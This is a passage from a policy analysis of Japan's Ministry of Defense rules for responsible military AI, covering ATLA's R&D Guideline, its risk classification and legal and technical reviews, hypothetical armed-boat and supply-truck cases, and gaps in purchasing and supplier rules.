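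The second principle requires legal compliance from research through to operations and repeats, without widening it, Japan's statement that it has no intention of developing fully autonomous lethal weapons. Under the third, the ministry accepts that an AI system's performance can change after a unit starts using it, so it requires testing beforehand, monitoring in use, regular reassessment, checks after updates and, if necessary, a return to an earlier version. Staff should also be able to trace the data and processing that influenced a decision, where this is technically possible and reasonable.

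Most of these commitments are more explicit than the Basic Policy but not new for Japan. The Political Declaration, which Japan had supported since 2023, already included training against automation bias, testing throughout a system's life and the ability to switch a system off. The ministry has now written these points into its own principles, where its staff are more likely to act on them. The clearest tightening is in the third principle, which requires the ministry to keep checking systems after it has approved them.

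The new approach may give AI systems more freedom in one respect. The ministry wants to move beyond having people merely confirm AI output, and to adjust supervision to the use and the risk. This makes sense for AI agents that carry out many steps in a row, because a person who approved every step would slow them down and might soon approve without looking. But an AI system may then act between human checks, so the limits people set on its authority beforehand matter a great deal.

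The ministry has left it to later plans to specify which missions and stages need supervision. The commander with fifteen seconds to decide would now have better training and a display showing the AI's confidence level, but would still not be guaranteed enough time to read the display.

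## How ATLA's research and purchases are checked

In the Basic Policy, the ministry promised a guideline for equipment research without mentioning ATLA. Because ATLA runs that research, the guideline in practice applies to ATLA.

Defense Minister Gen Nakatani announced the R&D Guideline on 6 June 2025. According to the English transcript, *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani* (2025), it is meant to manage risk properly in all the ministry's research and development programs and to let companies know what the ministry will expect of them. The ministry published it on ATLA's website, but it applies to the whole ministry. The R&D Guideline names ATLA only once, when it advises the agency to work closely with the services from the start of a project. Elsewhere it refers to a "project implementation office", which will usually be part of ATLA.

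### Small trials and early users

In the Basic Policy, the ministry argued that the usual way of developing software does not fully suit AI. In a traditional "waterfall" project, engineers write down all the requirements before they build, test and deliver the system. With machine learning, nobody can be sure at the outset that the data will support the idea. The ministry therefore wanted its researchers to borrow civilian methods where they fit, such as starting with a small trial that includes future users, building in short rounds, and continuing to improve the system with data from real use. Besides its research on AI that needs little data, it wanted to fund work on AI that can generate its own training data under set rules.

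The R&D Guideline describes how users could take part. ATLA would lend a prototype to a unit, the unit would try it out and evaluate it, and the engineers would improve it and send it back. The units that supply the data and the units that will maintain the equipment would also be involved from the start. Once tests show that a unit can manage the remaining risks, ATLA would hand that task to the unit. The ministry calls this approach "effective" but does not require it.

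Formal reviews are hard to combine with development in short rounds. A review before design approval is meant for a design that will change little afterwards, but engineers may retrain a model many times after that review. The ministry lets each project arrange its work flexibly, so ATLA has to decide how much a model can change before it needs another review.

### Sorting projects by risk

The R&D Guideline covers only machine learning, because it uses the Basic Policy's definition of AI. It applies mainly to projects that build a prototype. For each of these projects, the ministry asks whether the AI's output affects a function that can destroy something.

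If the answer is no, the project is low-risk. The project office then checks its own work against the ministry's seven technical requirements at ordinary progress meetings, and no separate body reviews it.

If the answer is yes, the project faces a legal and policy review before it starts. A project that fails is cancelled, while one that passes is labeled a "high-risk AI-equipped system" and goes on to a technical review. The label is a little misleading, because it applies only to projects the ministry has already judged lawful and acceptable.

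The question covers destruction in general, so the high-risk class includes weapons that would only ever hit uncrewed targets. It also covers the whole system the equipment belongs to, so a scout drone without weapons could be high-risk if its AI picks targets for a missile launcher in the same system. The classification can therefore depend on where ATLA draws the boundary of a "system", and the ministry gives no rule for that.

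### The legal and policy review

In this review, the project office answers questions at a ministry meeting that makes overall decisions on AI equipment. The reviewers must include legal experts and the offices responsible for legal matters. Because there is no prototype yet, they check the planned functions and uses against two requirements.

*A-1* is lawful use. The reviewers ask whether the concept:

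- avoids unnecessary suffering;
- can distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian objects, and attack only the military ones;
- includes ways to prevent attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage;
- allows precautions from the choice of a target through to the attack;
- is compatible with other international law and with Japanese law.

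*A-2* rules out lethal autonomous weapons that operate completely without human involvement. Its questions include whether the project is such a weapon, and whether the concept allows an appropriate level of human judgment and keeps the weapon within a responsible human chain of command.

The question about judgment is harder to satisfy, because reviewers could reject a weapon that has some human involvement but too little human judgment.

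The wording of A-1 also differs slightly between languages. The English version excludes projects that are "non-compliant" with the law, while the Japanese original excludes projects for which compliance *cannot be ensured*. The Japanese is somewhat stricter, because it would also exclude a weapon that might be lawful but whose makers cannot show how its users would keep it lawful. The English text is only a provisional translation, so the Japanese wording should take precedence.

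### The technical review

A project that passes then has to show that its prototype works as described in the approved concept. Ministry staff with expertise in AI meet to question the project office, and consult outside experts if necessary. They meet before the project starts and again before design approval, testing and operational use.

The reviewers apply seven requirements. To help, the ministry lists examples from the Responsible AI Toolkit, a collection of mostly open-source tools published by the US Department of Defense. Projects do not have to use these tools.

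| Requirement | What reviewers ask | Examples from the US toolkit |
|---|---|---|
| B-1: Human responsibility | Can the operator step in at the right time and to the right degree? Are the operator's role and responsibility clear? | None |
| B-2: Operator understanding | Can operators learn how the system behaves and where its limits are? Does the design prevent over-reliance? Can operators get faults corrected? | A nine-question test of how much people trust a system |
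| B-3: Fairness | Are there fairness requirements for the data? Is the model's bias within an acceptable level? | FairML, which checks how predictions relate to attributes such as gender and race |
| B-4: Verifiability and transparency | Can someone later check the data, methods and algorithms? Who is accountable for them? | Standard forms for describing datasets and models |
| B-5: Reliability and validity | Do the tests use several measures and realistic data? Is the system secure, easy to maintain and safe to connect to other equipment? | Software that simulates attacks on a model or measures its uncertainty |
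| B-6: Safety | Is there a mechanism to reduce malfunctions and serious accidents? | PyOD, which detects abnormal data |
| B-7: Legal compliance | Are there measures to keep operation within the law and internal rules? | None |

The toolkit helps most with properties that engineers can measure. The ministry lists no tool for B-1 or B-7, the requirements closest to the public debate about AI weapons, so reviewers must rely on their own judgment for those. Some of the fairness tools were made for civilian work and need adapting. For example, harmful bias in a ship detector would probably mean mistaking an unfamiliar type of fishing boat for a naval vessel.

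The ministry sets no pass marks, such as a maximum error rate. This is understandable, because a tolerable error rate for a mine detector would be far too high for a system that aims a gun. But the lack of pass marks gives reviewers a lot of discretion. A project that fails the legal and policy review is cancelled, but the ministry does not say what happens to one that fails a technical review.

### An armed boat and a supply truck

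Suppose ATLA wants to build an uncrewed patrol boat with a machine gun. An AI system would pick out hostile boats on camera and aim the gun, and an operator on shore would approve each burst. If the radio link failed, the boat would keep operating and fire without approval.

The project needs a legal and policy review because the AI's output aims the gun. Under A-1, the project office has to explain how the boat would tell a fishing boat from a military craft, and how the operator would call off an attack if civilians came too close. Under A-2, the obvious problem is the plan for a lost link, since nobody would exercise judgment over shots fired while the link was down. The office could argue that a person had sent the boat out and chosen the area. A simpler solution would be to lock the gun whenever the link fails, which could allow the project to pass.

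It would then be a high-risk system. The ministry does not assign particular requirements to particular milestones, but the technical review might go like this:

1. Before the project starts, reviewers check what the AI and the operator will each do, and where the training images will come from.
2. Before design approval, they check whether the operator has enough time and information to refuse a shot, and whether the gun locks even if the AI software crashes.
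3. Before testing, they check that the trials include fog, darkness, crowded fishing grounds and attempts to fool the camera.
4. Before operational use, they look at the results and at whether operators have learned the system's limits.

Suppose ATLA builds an uncrewed truck that carries water and ammunition to troops. Its AI finds a route and steers around obstacles but isn't connected to any weapon. The truck is low-risk, so only its project office has to check it against the seven requirements.

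A "low-risk" system can still kill someone, for example if a loaded truck fails to detect a soldier lying on the road. B-6 covers that danger, but the office that wants to finish the truck on time would also decide whether it is safe enough.

The truck's class could also change. If engineers later used its cameras to report enemy vehicles to a missile unit, the AI's output could affect a destructive function, and the project should go to the legal and policy review. The ministry describes no step for reclassifying a project partway through, so someone in the project office would have to notice the change.

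### The four projects the ministry cites

In a three-page summary, *The Significance of Establishing Guidelines for Responsible AI Application* (2025), the ministry cited four of its own research projects to show why it needed rules.

| Project | Fiscal years |
|---|---|
| Long-endurance uncrewed submersible | 2019–2024 |
| AI for drones | 2022–2027 |
| Combat-support uncrewed surface vessel | 2024–2030 |
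| Uncrewed ground vehicle system | 2025–2027 |

The ground vehicle project shows how hard it can be to sort a system into one class. The ministry's illustration includes vehicles that gather information, keep watch, carry supplies and move patients. These might all be low-risk as separate projects, but the illustration also shows the system destroying enemy ground vehicles. If the vehicles share information, a picture from one on watch could affect what another attacks.

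Of the four projects, only the ground vehicles could have gone through the R&D Guideline's full procedure from the beginning, and even their fiscal year had started two months before the R&D Guideline was issued. The submersible project had ended by March 2025, before the R&D Guideline existed, and work on AI for drones and the surface vessel was already under way. For projects that had already begun, the ministry said only that it would consider each case individually, taking into account the R&D Guideline's intent and the project's progress.

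This is sensible because stopping a vessel halfway through construction to review its original concept would be expensive, and some early decisions could not be reversed. But the surface vessel will be in research until fiscal 2030, which leaves plenty of time for a technical review of its later stages. The ministry has not said publicly whether it will hold one.

### Limits of the reviews

Almost everyone who takes part in a review works for the ministry, and The Japan Times called objectivity and reliability a key challenge for this reason. The ministry can ask outside experts for their opinion in the technical review, but it decides when to ask and does not give them a vote. It also does not say how independent the reviewers must be of the office they question.

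Internal reviewers can see secret performance data that an outside panel could not. Internal review is also compatible with the Political Declaration, which calls for auditing by a state's own defense staff. It would be a stronger safeguard if the reviewers came from outside ATLA and reported to someone who is not responsible for delivering the project.

The Japan Times also pointed out that the reviews depend on how much AI data companies will disclose, since some of it involves intellectual property. Requirement B-4 is most at risk. A company might let ATLA test its target detector but refuse to show how it collected the training images. Reviewers could then measure the detector's error rate in the tests, but it would be harder to explain the errors or predict where else it would fail. ATLA could write disclosure requirements into its contracts before work begins.

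The ministry left the details of the review procedure and the bodies that carry it out to separate rules. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published those rules, and there are no public reports of a completed review. ATLA may well have held reviews in private, but without published rules or results, outsiders cannot tell whether the procedure has ever changed or stopped a project. The ministry also called the R&D Guideline a "living document" and promised to update it, but version 1 still seems to be the only version.

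The R&D Guideline also covers only research and development. The final technical review takes place before operational use, and reviewers are supposed to check that the equipment will keep meeting the legal and policy requirements once a unit has it. They can check that it has the right functions, but they cannot know what a later update will do.

The ministry seems to have considered this problem while drafting. An appendix to the Japanese text quotes a B-5 question about the effects of retraining a model during operation, but that question is not in the list reviewers use. The question is probably left over from an earlier draft, and in the English version the ministry replaced it with one that matches the list. Its absence from the list matters because regular retraining is central to the ministry's plan for keeping its models accurate.

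### What covers finished products

ATLA also buys equipment that others have already developed. In *Direction of Defense Capability Transformation (2)* (2026), the ministry says it is acquiring as well as researching unmanned assets for intelligence, targeting, attacks and combat support. Its fiscal 2027 budget request includes attack drones and the joint command's decision-support system, which the ministry wants to base on foreign technology.

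If the ministry had ATLA develop a prototype of that decision-support system, the project might well need a legal and policy review, because the system would help select targets and its output could affect an attack. If the ministry bought a finished product instead, the R&D Guideline does not seem to apply, even though the software would do the same job. The guideline might or might not apply to a product that a company adapts with Japanese data.

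The Basic Policy partly fills the gap, because in it the ministry promised to confirm that equipment is lawful, including equipment it buys. But the ministry published no list of questions or reviewers for purchases. On "responsible use", which is broader than legality, it promised only to keep studying measures for the equipment's whole life.

The Defense AI Vision goes further, because its principles on legal compliance and continued testing would apply to foreign decision-support software. But the principles don't specify who decides whether a purchased product is good enough, or whether anyone can stop the purchase. The R&D Guideline specifies both for research projects that need a legal and policy review.

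The ministry could close most of the gap by asking the same A and B questions before it buys a product. Some would be harder to answer, because a foreign supplier may have finished training its model years earlier and may not want to disclose the training data. ATLA would then have to rely more on its own tests, and could refuse the product if the results were not convincing.

A new purchasing scheme blurs the line between research and buying. According to *为吸纳尖端技术日政府拉拢科创企业入局防卫* (2026), a report by China's state broadcaster CCTV, the ministry planned to sign contracts with several companies at once and narrow the field in stages. It would pay necessary costs in advance during development and demonstration so start-ups short of cash could take part. The first call for proposals, due to open on 2 October 2026, included small attack drones that companies could mass-produce cheaply, using Japanese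 parts as far as possible.

If those drones use AI, the R&D Guideline appears to cover their development stage as prototype work. ATLA might then have to review several competing designs before choosing one. This would take its reviewers more time, but they could compare the designs' safety while ATLA can still drop one without losing the whole project.

### The Vision's rules on suppliers

The fourth of the Vision's five principles is to ensure that the ministry can independently keep using the technology and data it needs. 日本時事新聞 reports that the ministry wants to avoid depending on one supplier and also to decide for itself when to update, improve, stop or replace a system it has bought.

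The ministry checks whether it can take its data and the system's specifications elsewhere when a contract ends, according to 日本時事新聞. Without the specifications, a new supplier may not know how the old system organised the data and so may be unable to make much use of it. The ministry's comparison of lifetime costs will include reassessment and the people who check and correct the AI's output, so a cheap product that needs constant correction may cost more overall.

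The ministry will compare products on performance, safety and continuity of supply, and does not plan to prefer Japanese ones automatically. 小島 suspects that the ministry assumes it will use American companies' models and mainly wants to stay free to switch or stop. That seems reasonable, especially since the ministry also wants its AI systems to work more closely with those of the United States. Closer connections between the two countries' systems may make it harder for Japan to replace its own, even if the contract allows it.

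The supplier rules affect whether the safety rules can work. Suppose a foreign company updates its software and the new version starts confusing civilian ships with military ones. The Vision calls for a return to an earlier version when necessary, but the ministry can do that only if its contract lets it delay updates, keep the old version and test both. Independence from a supplier does not guarantee that a system is lawful or safe. The ministry could own all its data, have three alternative suppliers and still buy a target-selection tool that leads commanders to rely on it too much.
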